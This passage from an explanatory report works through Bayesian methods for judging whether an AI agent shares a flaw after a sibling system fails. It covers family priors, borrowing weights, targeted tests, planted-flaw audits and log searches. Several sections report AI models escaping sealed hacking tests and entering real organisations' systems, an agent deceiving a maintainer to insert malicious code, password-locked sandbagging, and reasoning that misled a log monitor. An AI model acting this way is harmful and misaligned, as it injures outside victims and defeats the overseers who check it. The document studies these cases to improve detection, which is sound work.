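2. Each product's p comes from a distribution that describes its family. The values are close together in a consistent family and spread out in an erratic one.
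3. The assessor doesn't know the family's distribution, and so has a prior over the possible distributions.

The third level connects the products. A clean record for another member of B's family makes it more likely that the family is a good one, which raises confidence in B's system too.

Let M be the probability that a product picked at random from the family completes N runs without a failure. The assessor is uncertain about M. If three siblings have each completed N clean runs, the probability that a new product will do the same is

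E[M⁴] ÷ E[M³],

where E is the average over the assessor's prior. This is the probability that four products all run clean, divided by the probability that three do.

Littlewood and Wright calculated results for twelve priors, with N at ten million. The first prior is close to ignorance, and an assessor who holds it expects a product to fail, on average, about one time in four. This assessor gives a new product a 0.06 chance of surviving ten million uses. This rises to 0.75 if three similar products have each survived ten million uses. If the product itself has survived ten million uses, its chance of surviving ten million more is 0.96, or 0.99 with both kinds of evidence.

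The product's own record was much stronger evidence than three perfect records from its siblings. The siblings' records did cut the chance of a failure in the next ten million uses from 0.04 to 0.01, and Littlewood and Wright point out that such evidence costs the developer little or nothing. But the figure of 0.75 hardly changed across the first eight priors. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that with very long records it approaches (k − 1)/k, where k counts the new product as well as its siblings. If they are right, an assessor would need 19 perfect siblings to reach 0.95, and 99 to reach 0.99.

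Some assessors would learn nothing from siblings because they are already almost certain what the family is like. Under the ninth prior, the assessor gives a new product a 0.87 chance of surviving, with or without the siblings' three clean records. The product's own clean record still raises that chance to 0.99, because the assessor knows the family well but doesn't know which of its members this product is.

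Littlewood and Wright also warn against summarising these beliefs by the average value of p. After three clean siblings, the average under the first prior is 0.014, or one failure in 72 uses. A system that failed that often would have no realistic chance of surviving ten million uses, yet the model's probability of survival is 0.75. The average is high because the assessor still allows a small chance that the new product is very unreliable.

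They left the case of failed siblings open, but it is not hard to work out approximately for their first prior. When N is large, E[Mᵏ] is close to 1/(k ln N) under that prior. For ten million uses, ln N is about 16.1, so E[M] is 0.062, which matches their figure. The ratio E[M⁴] ÷ E[M³] is 3/4, as they conjectured. If one of the three siblings failed at least once, the ratio becomes

E[(1 − M)M³] ÷ E[(1 − M)M²] = (1/3 − 1/4) ÷ (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/2.

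In the next table, the first two rows are Littlewood and Wright's results and the others come from this approximation.

| Records of three earlier products | Chance that an untried product survives ten million uses | Chance that it survives ten million more, after ten million clean |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| All clean | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| One failed | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Two failed | 0.25 | 0.95 |
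| All failed | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The siblings' records matter a great deal for an untried product but very little for one with a long clean record of its own. Even if all three siblings failed, a product that has survived ten million uses still has a 92% chance of surviving ten million more.

In the third row, a record of one failure among three siblings raises the chance that an untried product is sound from 0.06 to 0.50, because this assessor expected nearly every product to fail and two of the three survived. Whether a mixed record raises or lowers confidence depends on what the assessor expected of the family. A developer who expected all three to be sound would become less confident after seeing the same record.

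### More siblings or longer records

A developer could learn about a group of similar systems by looking at more of them or at longer records from the same ones. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) compares the two as ways to learn how often a development process produces perfect systems, meaning systems that will never fail however long they run.

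In Zhao and colleagues' simplest example, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process is good enough, meaning that fewer than 90% of its products are perfect, and a 10% doubt that at least 99% are. Every imperfect product fails at the same known rate, and all the siblings have clean records. Zhao and colleagues then take the worst case consistent with those two beliefs. The table shows how much of the 5% doubt remains, according to their formula.

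| Failure rate of an imperfect product | Clean runs per sibling | Doubt with 10 siblings | Doubt with 50 siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.96% | 4.80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.90% | 0.29% |

In the first two rows, increasing the number of siblings from 10 to 50 reduces the doubt by a factor of about 40, while running each sibling a hundred times as often makes no visible difference. An imperfect product that fails once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly fail within 10,000, so 10,000 runs per sibling already show which siblings are perfect, and only testing another sibling can provide new information about the process.

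In the lower two rows, by contrast, longer records help more than additional ones. If imperfect products fail only once in a million runs, 10,000 clean runs provide almost no evidence about any of them, so 50 such records are barely better than 10. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, building 50 systems also costs far more than running extra tests, and an assessor will rarely have that many similar products.

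Their more realistic model drops the assumption of a single known failure rate. With very limited prior beliefs, ten clean siblings surprisingly *increased* the doubt, from 5% to 5.7%, because the clean records favoured whichever process was least likely to produce a visibly unreliable product. In the worst case, that process made slightly fewer than 90% of its products perfect, and the rest were all reliable enough to pass the tests. To get useful answers, the assessor had to state more beliefs, including an upper limit on how often the process makes an imperfect product that passes. With one such set of beliefs, 50 clean siblings reduced the doubt to 0.05%, but with another, which used 92% instead of 99% as the higher standard, ten clean siblings raised it to 8.3%.

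None of these siblings failed, but the comparison also suggests how B should interpret failures. Failures in five separate siblings would be much stronger evidence about the family than twenty failures in one sibling, which would mostly be evidence about that sibling.

### When one of three siblings proves bad

A smaller model shows how bad news from a sibling combines with B's own tests. Suppose that a good family produces bad systems 5% of the time and a poor family produces them 50% of the time. B gives a probability of 0.8 that its own family is good. A bad system fails once in 1,000 runs, and a sound one does not fail. Before any other evidence, the chance that B's system is bad is

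0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

This 14% covers any serious defect, so it is much larger than the prior flaw probability, π, which concerned one particular flaw.

Now B learns that, of three siblings with long records in real use, one has proved bad and two have proved sound. The probability of exactly one bad sibling in three is 3 × 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.135, in a good family, and 3 × 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.375, in a poor one. The news therefore multiplies the odds that the family is poor by about 2.8, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.41. The chance that B's own system is bad becomes

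0.59 × 0.05 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.23.

If B's tests can reveal a bad system's failures, its 3,000 clean runs then multiply the odds that it is bad by 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. The probability that B is bad falls to 1.5%, compared with 0.8% without the evidence from its siblings. The last column of the table gives the results when the blind-test probability, b, is 0.2.

| Siblings that prove bad | Before B's tests | After 3,000 clean runs, b = 0 | After 3,000 clean runs, b = 0.2 |
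|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 14% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| None of three | 6.6% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| One of three | 23% | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Two of three | 47% | 4.2% | 17% |
| All three | 50% | 4.7% | 19% |

B's own tests outweigh the siblings' records because they bear directly on whether B's system is bad, while the records bear only on the family. However many siblings fail, B can conclude at most that its family is poor, and half the systems from a poor family are sound. The family evidence can therefore raise the odds that B's system is bad by at most about sixfold, from 0.14 ÷ 0.86 to 1. The single bad sibling raised them by a factor of 1.9, and about 630 clean runs cancel that increase. With b at 0.2, it takes about 880 runs, whereas for the specific flaw no number of clean runs could cancel A's report at that value of b.

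This advantage disappears if B's tests are too short to expose a bad system. Suppose a bad system fails only once in 100,000 runs. B's 3,000 clean runs then lower the chance that B is bad only from 23.4% to 22.9%. Siblings that have served millions of users may have revealed failures that a year of testing B could not have reproduced. In that case, their records are the better evidence.

The result also depends on how different B thinks the two kinds of family are. If a poor family produced bad systems only 10% of the time, one bad sibling out of three would raise B's estimate from 6% to 6.5%. An assessor who thinks all developers in an industry are about equally careful learns little from any one of them.

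B also has to know how it heard about the siblings. In the calculation, it knew the outcome for all three. If it knew only that at least one of the three had proved bad, the chance that its own system is bad would be 32% before testing. The chance in the calculation was lower because B also knew that the other two siblings were sound, which developers seldom announce.

Statisticians have tried to correct for this kind of selection. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) describes a study of items manufactured in lots, where some inspectors had sampled at random and others had taken whatever items were convenient. The model treated the lots as members of a family and included a parameter for how much more likely the convenience samples were to contain the feature of interest. Using both kinds of sample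 gave a more precise estimate than using the random samples alone. However, the data were not enough to tell whether the convenience samples were more or less likely to contain the feature. Wilson and colleagues recommend modelling the selection process itself when it is understood.

B could easily make two further mistakes with family evidence. The model assumes that, given the family, each sibling's p is a separate draw. Three products built on one base model don't meet that condition, so B should treat a defect they all inherited as one bad draw. The second mistake is to count A's system as sound again once A has repaired it. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on testing a single system, which found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. The case for keeping the failure is stronger here, because B wants to know how often this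 way of working produces a bad system, and a later repair doesn't change that.

### Borrowing part of another system's record

B may have only one sibling with a detailed record, which is too little to learn what the family is like. Medical statisticians face a similar problem. A new trial compares treated patients with a control group, and earlier trials may have had very similar control groups. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* that using the old data lets researchers recruit fewer patients, which saves money and time and may be more ethical. But the old patients may have differed from the new ones, so researchers often give the old data less than full weight.

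Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a simple way of doing this. They raise the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data for each possible value of the unknown quantity, to a power between 0 and 1:

prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^w × (prior before the old data).

If the weight w is 0, the old data have no effect, and if it is 1, each old observation counts as much as a new one. For failure counts, a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as dividing the old record by ten, so 20 failures in 10,000 runs count as 2 in 1,000.

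Suppose that is the record of B's sibling, and B has had no failures in 3,000 runs. B starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with little information, which has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the data. B's estimate of its failure probability is then

p ≈ (0.5 + 20w) ÷ (3,001 + 10,000w).

| Weight on the sibling's record, w | Estimated failures per 10,000 runs |
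|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 |

The estimate changes ninefold depending on the weight given to the sibling's record, and B's own record gives no basis for choosing that weight. Half weight gives nearly the same estimate as full weight, so a developer who picks 0.5 as a compromise is in practice counting the sibling's record almost in full.

The weight given to the old data can decide a study's conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed a trial of the drug zidovudine in 183 patients with HIV, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. They tried several different priors for the weight and updated each with the data. When the average weight was 0.02, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57, where negative values favour the drug, so the result was inconclusive. When the average weight was 0.53, the interval ran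 from −0.72 to −0.01 and just excluded zero. They recommend repeating the analysis with both small and large weights rather than relying on a single choice.

The product-family model can suggest a weight. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, established formal links between the two approaches and used them to derive a guide value. When the data follow a normal distribution and there is one old study, the matching weight is

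w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2τ²n₀/σ²),

where n₀ is the number of old observations, σ² is the variance of a single observation, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across the family. For B, σ² is about 0.002, the sibling's failure rate. If B thinks that values of p in its family have a standard deviation of 0.001, then w is about 0.09 and the estimate is about 5.9 failures per 10,000 runs. The normal distribution is a poor approximation for failures this rare, so B should use 0.09 only as a starting point.

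The formula also limits how much one sibling can contribute, however many runs it has. As n₀ grows, w shrinks, and w × n₀ never exceeds σ²/(2τ²). In this example that limit is 1,000, so the sibling's record is never worth more than 1,000 of B's own runs. Zhao and colleagues' result has the same explanation, because beyond a certain point a longer record gives a more exact value for the sibling's p but no further information about B's.

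If B has several siblings, it could weight each one separately, as Ibrahim and Chen suggest doing with several earlier studies. A sibling with users like B's would then count for more than one that does quite different work.

### When the two records disagree

The sibling's record and B's don't agree well. If B's system failed as often as the sibling's, once in 500 runs, it would have had only about one chance in 400 of passing all 3,000 runs. Combining the records with a fixed weight averages them whether or not they agree.

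Schmidli and colleagues' method relies less on the old data when the new data disagree. It first fits a family model to the old control groups and uses it to predict the new one. They call this prediction a meta-analytic-predictive prior. The robust version mixes that prior with a vague one that takes nothing from the old data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, a 2026 paper, treats the two parts as rival models, one for borrowing from the old data and one for ignoring them, and interprets the weight on the vague part as the researcher's scepticism about the old data. Researchers choose the starting weights, but Bayes' rule then shifts them towards whichever part predicted the new data better.

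For example, the designers of a trial of the drug secukinumab had data on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials, which implied that about a quarter of such patients would respond to a placebo. In the new trial, one of six placebo patients responded, much as expected. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) examines a hypothetical result in which four of the six responded. That outcome had a probability of 0.043 under the old data and 0.143 under a uniform prior, which was the robust part of the mixture. Without the robust part, the estimated response rate would have been 31%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%, even though two thirds of the new placebo patients had responded. With equal starting weights on the two parts, the weight on the old data would have fallen to 0.23 and the estimate would have been about 55%.

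The same method applies to B, with equal starting weights on a prior based on its sibling's full record and on the Jeffreys prior. The next table compares the outcome with the result of using fixed weights, for B's actual 3,000 clean runs and for a hypothetical 10,000.

| Treatment of the sibling's record | Failures per 10,000 after 3,000 clean runs | After 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.7 | 0.5 |
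| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Full weight | 15.8 | 10.2 |
| Robust prior | 6.0 | 0.5 |

After 3,000 clean runs, the weight on the sibling has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.31. By 10,000 it is about 0.0001, and B's estimate is the same as it would be without the sibling's data. *WOW* (2025) describes two newer methods that adjust the borrowing in other ways. One compares the gap between old and new data with the smallest difference a doctor would care about. The other checks how surprising the new data would be if the old data were a good guide.

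When the new data conflict with the earlier evidence, all of these methods favour the new data. That is reasonable in a drug trial, where researchers can usually tell whether a patient has responded. But B's tests may be unable to detect the kind of failure that its sibling had. If so, B would have passed 10,000 runs however likely it was to fail in that way, and the robust prior would have discarded the only useful evidence.

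Allowing for this possibility changes the result. Suppose B gives a 0.2 probability that its tests cannot detect such failures. A system like the sibling's would then have at least a 20% chance of producing B's clean record, instead of less than one in a million. The weight on the sibling stays close to its starting value of 0.50, at 0.49 after both 3,000 and 10,000 clean runs. The clean record no longer shows that B's system differs from its sibling, since tests that cannot detect the failures would explain the disagreement just as well.

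Engineers have proposed reporting a conflict between prior beliefs and new data instead of resolving it. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems Under Prior-Data Conflict*, give the example of an expert who expects a component to last nine weeks on average and whose opinion counts for as much as two observations. Two components then fail after one week and two weeks. The standard calculation gives a new average of 6.4 weeks, with more certainty than before. An expert who expected seven weeks and saw components last six and seven would end up with almost the same beliefs. Walter and Coolen call this a false sense of certainty.

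Their remedy is to use a set of priors. In their example, the expert's average lifetime ranges from nine to eleven weeks, and the opinion counts for two to five observations. The set of conclusions is narrower than the set of priors when two components last ten and eleven weeks, but about as wide when they last one and two weeks, so in that case the new data add no precision.

B can get much the same effect by reporting its estimate for every weight from 0 to 1. With a sibling that failed 20 times in 10,000 runs, the range is 1.7 to 15.8 failures per 10,000. If the sibling had failed only twice, the range would have been 1.7 to 1.9, and the choice of weight would have made little difference.

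If B's tests can't detect the failure, even the top of the wider range is too low, because the estimate at a weight of 1 still includes B's 3,000 clean runs as real successes. Without those runs, the sibling's record gives about 20 failures per 10,000.

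## Choosing the next tests and acting in the meantime

After A's report and 3,000 clean runs of its own, Developer B puts the probability of the shared flaw at 9.6%. More runs of the same tests would hardly lower that estimate, so B will learn more from tests built around the failure that A reported.

### Tests aimed at the reported cause

A's agent failed after it opened a web page containing hidden instructions. Suppose that one in 20 of B's old runs included such a page. B could write new tests in which every run includes one, along with a confidential file the agent can access. The detection probability, d, would then rise from 0.001 to 0.02. The blind-test probability, b, should fall, say from 0.2 to 0.02, because B's staff know that the trigger is present and what failure to look for.

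The table leaves out B's 3,000 old runs and starts from the 30.7% that B reached after A's report alone.

| Clean runs | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 100 targeted | 6.2% |
| 200 targeted | 1.6% |
| 300 targeted | 1.0% |
| 1,000 targeted | 0.9% |
| 10,000 of the old kind | 8.1% |

Adding the old runs to the 300 targeted ones would lower the 1.0% to 0.24% if the two sets of tests miss flaws for unrelated reasons, but only to 0.9% if whatever made the new tests miss the flaw would also have made the old ones miss it. B will rarely know which case is closer to the truth, so leaving out the old runs is a sensible precaution.

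The 1.0% also assumes that the targeted tests would reveal the flaw whatever caused A's failure. B gave some weight to causes it had not thought of, and tests built around hidden instructions might never reveal a flaw with one of those causes. If they can't, the probability after 300 clean runs is 6.2%. If A confirms that the base model caused its failure, the carry-over probability, s, rises to 0.6, but B's tests are then aimed at the right cause, and 300 clean runs lower the probability to 3.3%. B can therefore end up with a lower estimate after bad news about the cause, once it has tested for that cause.

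A targeted test is more convincing if a system that should fail it does fail. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which its models faced a hacking exercise that they could not complete honestly. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, trained to be more willing to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored), attacked it in 38% of runs. Scientists call such a case a positive control. Without it, the production models' results might have meant only that the scenario could not provoke an attack.

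The control doesn't show that the test would catch a tendency weaker than the variant's. Simulations can also distort behaviour. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, every model that took severely harmful actions had expressed the correct belief that the situation was at least partly fake.

### Planting known flaws

B has so far only assumed that b is 0.02. To test that assumption, one team can plant flaws in copies of the system, and a second team, which doesn't know which copies have flaws, can run the targeted tests on them. If the tests miss 5% of planted flaws, the chance of finding all 59 out of 59 is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Finding 59 of 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and finding 149 of 149 supports one below 2%. If the testers miss one flaw, B needs 93 planted flaws to support the 5% limit and 236 to support the 2% limit.

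The stricter limit can be worth the extra work. If A has identified the base model as the cause, 300 clean runs leave B at 7.4% when b is 0.05 and at 3.3% when b is 0.02.

The planted flaws must differ from one another, because testers would probably find either all of 59 identical flaws or none of them. Some copies should also have no flaw, because testers who flag every copy will never miss a flaw. If testers miss 5% of flawed copies but wrongly flag 60% of sound ones, a clean verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, which is much weaker evidence than you might expect from the miss rate alone.

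AI researchers have run exercises of this kind, and the results so far are well short of 59 out of 59. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding what a model can do. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three decoys.

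With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors then got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that one auditing team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

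Human auditors can't easily repeat such a game once they know the answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue.

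If B's auditors missed 42% of flaws and never raised a false alarm, a clean verdict would lower B's 30.7% only to about 16%. B's auditors have an easier task than the agent had, because they know what kind of failure they are looking for. The agent's results show how much the choice of test matters. In one group of models, ordinary conversation exposed a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while two of the other tools each exposed it in 15.

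How a flaw is planted also affects how hard it is to find. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues used different training methods to instil them and to stop the models from disclosing them. B should therefore plant its flaws in several ways.

Whichever way B plants flaws, they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. They may be easier because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow training changes only a small part of a model, while a flaw that arises by itself may be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues note that deliberate training can also make a flaw harder to find than one that arises by accident. B can't correct for this bias without knowing its direction, so even after finding 149 of 149 planted flaws, it should also try a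 value of b above 0.02. B can make the exercise more realistic by restoring real faults that it fixed in earlier versions.

### Searching old logs

B's logs may already contain evidence of the flaw, which a retrospective review like Anthropic's of 141,006 test runs could reveal.

B should search the logs mainly for actions. For A's failure, the actions to look for are opening an outside web page and then sending a file to an address the user had not supplied. A model's own account of its actions can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI system that reads logs, on the record of a model that had uploaded malicious software to a public site. The model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another incident,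 the monitor detected the problem only because the model had remarked on the harm it was doing. B should therefore search the logs both with and without the reasoning.

The review should go back to the day B adopted the element it shares with A and include tests run with outside partners. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of logs from tests with internet access. Its staff found the logs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. A developer that deleted its logs after three months could not have found it. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it.

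Reading a random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose 5 of B's 2 million past sessions contain the failure. If B's staff read 20,000 sessions chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 45% of the logs. A better method is to run a quick automatic search for every session with the suspicious actions, then examine those closely.

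Anthropic used two stages like this in its second review. It scanned about 481 million logs for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude examine the 9.2 million logs flagged by the scan. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search worked, but finding four out of four suggests only that the search misses fewer than 53% of such incidents, and the staff who designed it already knew about those four.

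B can't verify its first stage by sampling the logs that the search discarded. If B reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing, up to one in 1,000 could still contain a failure, or nearly 2,000 failures among 2 million sessions. B would do better to add doctored logs containing known failures and count how many the search flags.

If the review finds the failure, B knows it has the flaw and no longer needs the calculation. The value of a clean review depends on which logs it covers. B has already counted its 3,000 test runs, so rereading those logs only reduces the chance that its staff overlooked something. If B removes the 5% it allowed for such an oversight, b falls from 0.20 to about 0.15 and the probability of the flaw falls from 9.6% to 8.0%.

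Logs from real use are new evidence. Suppose that if B has the flaw, there is a 0.5 chance that it caused no failures in the logged sessions, and a 0.1 chance that a review would miss the failures if it did cause them. A clean review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. This lowers the probability of the flaw from 9.6% to 5.5%, as long as the review and B's tests would miss the flaw for different reasons.

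### Credit after a fix

If B finds a failure and repairs the fault, it has to decide how much its earlier clean runs still count. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that it can be too lenient to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the original test from the beginning. This rule gives the system no credit for its past successes, but it also ignores the failure.

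Their example came from the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The goal was 99% confidence that the failure probability, p, was below 0.001. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean runs, or 6,635 runs in total if one of them fails. A system that fails on its first run should therefore complete 6,634 more without failure, not another 4,602. Repeating the 4,602-run test would also let a bad system eventually pass by luck, given enough attempts. If p is exactly 0.001 and repairs between attempts don't lower it, the system has a 1% chance of passing on any one attempt but an 18% chance of passing at least once in 20.

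Littlewood and Wright preferred a different goal, a high probability that the system will complete a stated number of future uses without failing. They set it at a 99% chance of 46 uses without a failure, which also requires 4,602 test runs if none fails. The next table compares what the two goals require after one failure.

| Run on which the system fails | Further clean runs for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Further clean runs for a 99% chance of 46 clean uses |
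|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the first goal, a failure late in the test leaves the system with an easier test than it originally faced, while the second goal always makes the new test harder than the original. It is always harder because the chance of a future without failures depends on the average value of p, which is (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after r failures in n runs. One failure doubles that average, so the system needs about twice as many runs to bring it back down.

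Both calculations assume that the repair changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption because nobody knows how much the repaired fault had contributed to p, and a single fault can contribute very little. They also admit that their rules are not cautious enough about bad repairs. A bad repair can add a new fault that makes the system far worse, and they had no model for that.

These rules apply only to runs that resemble real use, so B cannot use them for its targeted runs. If a targeted run exposes the flaw, B should repeat the targeted tests on the repaired system with new wording and new kinds of page, because the repair may block the attack B found without fixing the underlying weakness.

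### Deciding whether to pause

While it tests, B must decide whether to keep its product running. It can compare the cost of a pause with the loss it should expect if it carries on:

expected loss = probability of the flaw × loss if the flaw is present.

Suppose the targeted tests will take a week, and pausing for that week would cost $200,000. Attackers can now read about A's failure, so B expects about five leaks that week if its system has the flaw. If B's customers are hospitals and each leak would do $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $5 million times the 0.096 probability of the flaw, or $480,000, so B should pause. If its customers mostly handle less sensitive files and each leak would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $96,000, so B should carry on.

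The flaw is equally probable in both cases, but the break-even probability, which is the cost of the pause divided by the loss if the flaw is present, is 4% for the hospitals and 20% for the other customers. B can also use these thresholds to see which evidence could change its decision. For the hospitals, 10,000 runs of the old kind would leave the probability at 8.1%, which is too high to end the pause. If A named its agent software as the cause, the probability would fall to 1.5% and B could resume. For the other customers, B should pause if A named the base model, because the probability would rise to 27%.

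A more cautious developer might follow Salako and Muhammad's conservative approach and use the worst value in its range, which is 28% for B. The expected loss would then be $280,000 even for the less sensitive files, so B would pause in both cases.

The loss must include harm to other people. B bears the losses from a pause, but its customers suffer most of the damage from a leak, so counting only B's own losses would favour carrying on. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that which risks are tolerable is a social and political question that depends partly on who bears the risk and who benefits.

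Pausing one feature can be better than pausing the whole product. Suppose B could stop its agent from sending files for a week at a cost of $20,000, and this would prevent nine leaks in ten. For the hospitals, the expected cost would be $20,000 plus a tenth of $480,000, or $68,000, which is less than the cost of either a full pause or carrying on. But B must enforce the restriction without relying on the filter it shares with A.

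A developer can also pause testing before it has confirmed an incident. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it found signs in logs that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the first three incidents the next day.

### What to write down

Other people can check B's decision only if B records its reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. They want the case to record doubts about any step, called defeaters, and to keep the ones the developer has answered so that later reviewers can see the answers. They also separate what a test measured from what the developer concludes from it, so B's conclusion that the flaw is probably absent needs its own argument.

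B's record for its hospital customers could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causes considered | Base model obeys web pages (weight 0.4), agent software presents web text as orders (0.4), unknown (0.2) |
| Prior flaw probability, π | 0.01, set before A's report |
| Carry-over probability, s | 0.3, range 0.18 to 0.35 |
| Detection probability, d | 0.001, range 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Blind-test probability, b | 0.2, range 0.05 to 0.5 |
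| Probability of the flaw | 9.6%, range 1.1% to 28% |
| Decision | Pause, because the break-even probability is 4% |
| Results that would end the pause | A names its agent software as the cause (1.5%), or A names the base model and B completes 300 clean targeted runs with b at 0.02 (3.3%) |

Each number should have a reason beside it, such as the filter's version number or the count of planted flaws the testers found. A reviewer who disagrees with a number can then change it and see whether the decision changes. B should fill in the last row before it runs the new tests, because a developer losing money every day will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

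## Two cases: AI cyber evaluations in 2026 and COX-2 painkillers in 2004

Developer B is imaginary, so the method needs checking against real events. In July 2026, a failure at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its old test logs. In the autumn of 2004, the failure of one painkiller led researchers to re-examine a trial of another. Both reviews found harm in records that had seemed to show none.

### What Anthropic's old logs contained

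On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed hacking test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had been running hacking tests since February 2025 and had noticed nothing similar. It searched 141,006 old runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. These made up three separate incidents, and four of the runs hit the same organisation. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had known anything was wrong. The first two victims Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed either.

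Until then, Anthropic had mostly checked its evaluations by running automated reviews on a sample of the logs afterwards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Suppose staff had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, and would have recognised a break-in if they saw one. The chance that the sample included at least one of the six bad runs is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.042.

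A clean sample would therefore have had a likelihood ratio of 0.96, which is almost no evidence. Staff would have needed to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the six runs. Even then, they would have had only about a 13% chance of finding all three incidents, because two of them consisted of a single run each.

Anthropic's pre-release safety tests were no better as evidence. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The blind-test probability, b, was therefore close to 1 for a failure that occurred only under those conditions.

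By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team did see early signs in late May, when an agent reached the internet without permission and used a makeshift message board. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI repaired the affected software and resumed its hacking tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days. A developer's estimate of b should therefore include the chance that one team notices a failure but the people assessing the system never hear of it.

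### Three routes to the internet

According to OpenAI (2026), its test gave the models no direct internet access, so they got out through the flaw in the package software. Claude could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left its test environment connected. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no connection.

The flaw that let OpenAI's models out therefore played no part in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic had reason to review its own tests because they were broadly similar to OpenAI's. Both companies gave very capable models hacking tasks, with the usual safeguards off, in environments they believed were sealed. Anthropic could have missed the problem if it had checked only whether it used the same package software in the same way. Instead, it looked for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from a test that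 should have been closed, which allowed it to find a failure with a different cause.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, soon became the third organisation to report something similar. It had given agents a hacking exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent had to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools.

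| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Models exploited an unknown flaw | Connection left open by mistake | AISI allowed access |
| Difficulty of the task | Many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved | In two of the first three incidents, Claude couldn't reach its simulated target | Hard, and a prompt error made some runs look impossible |
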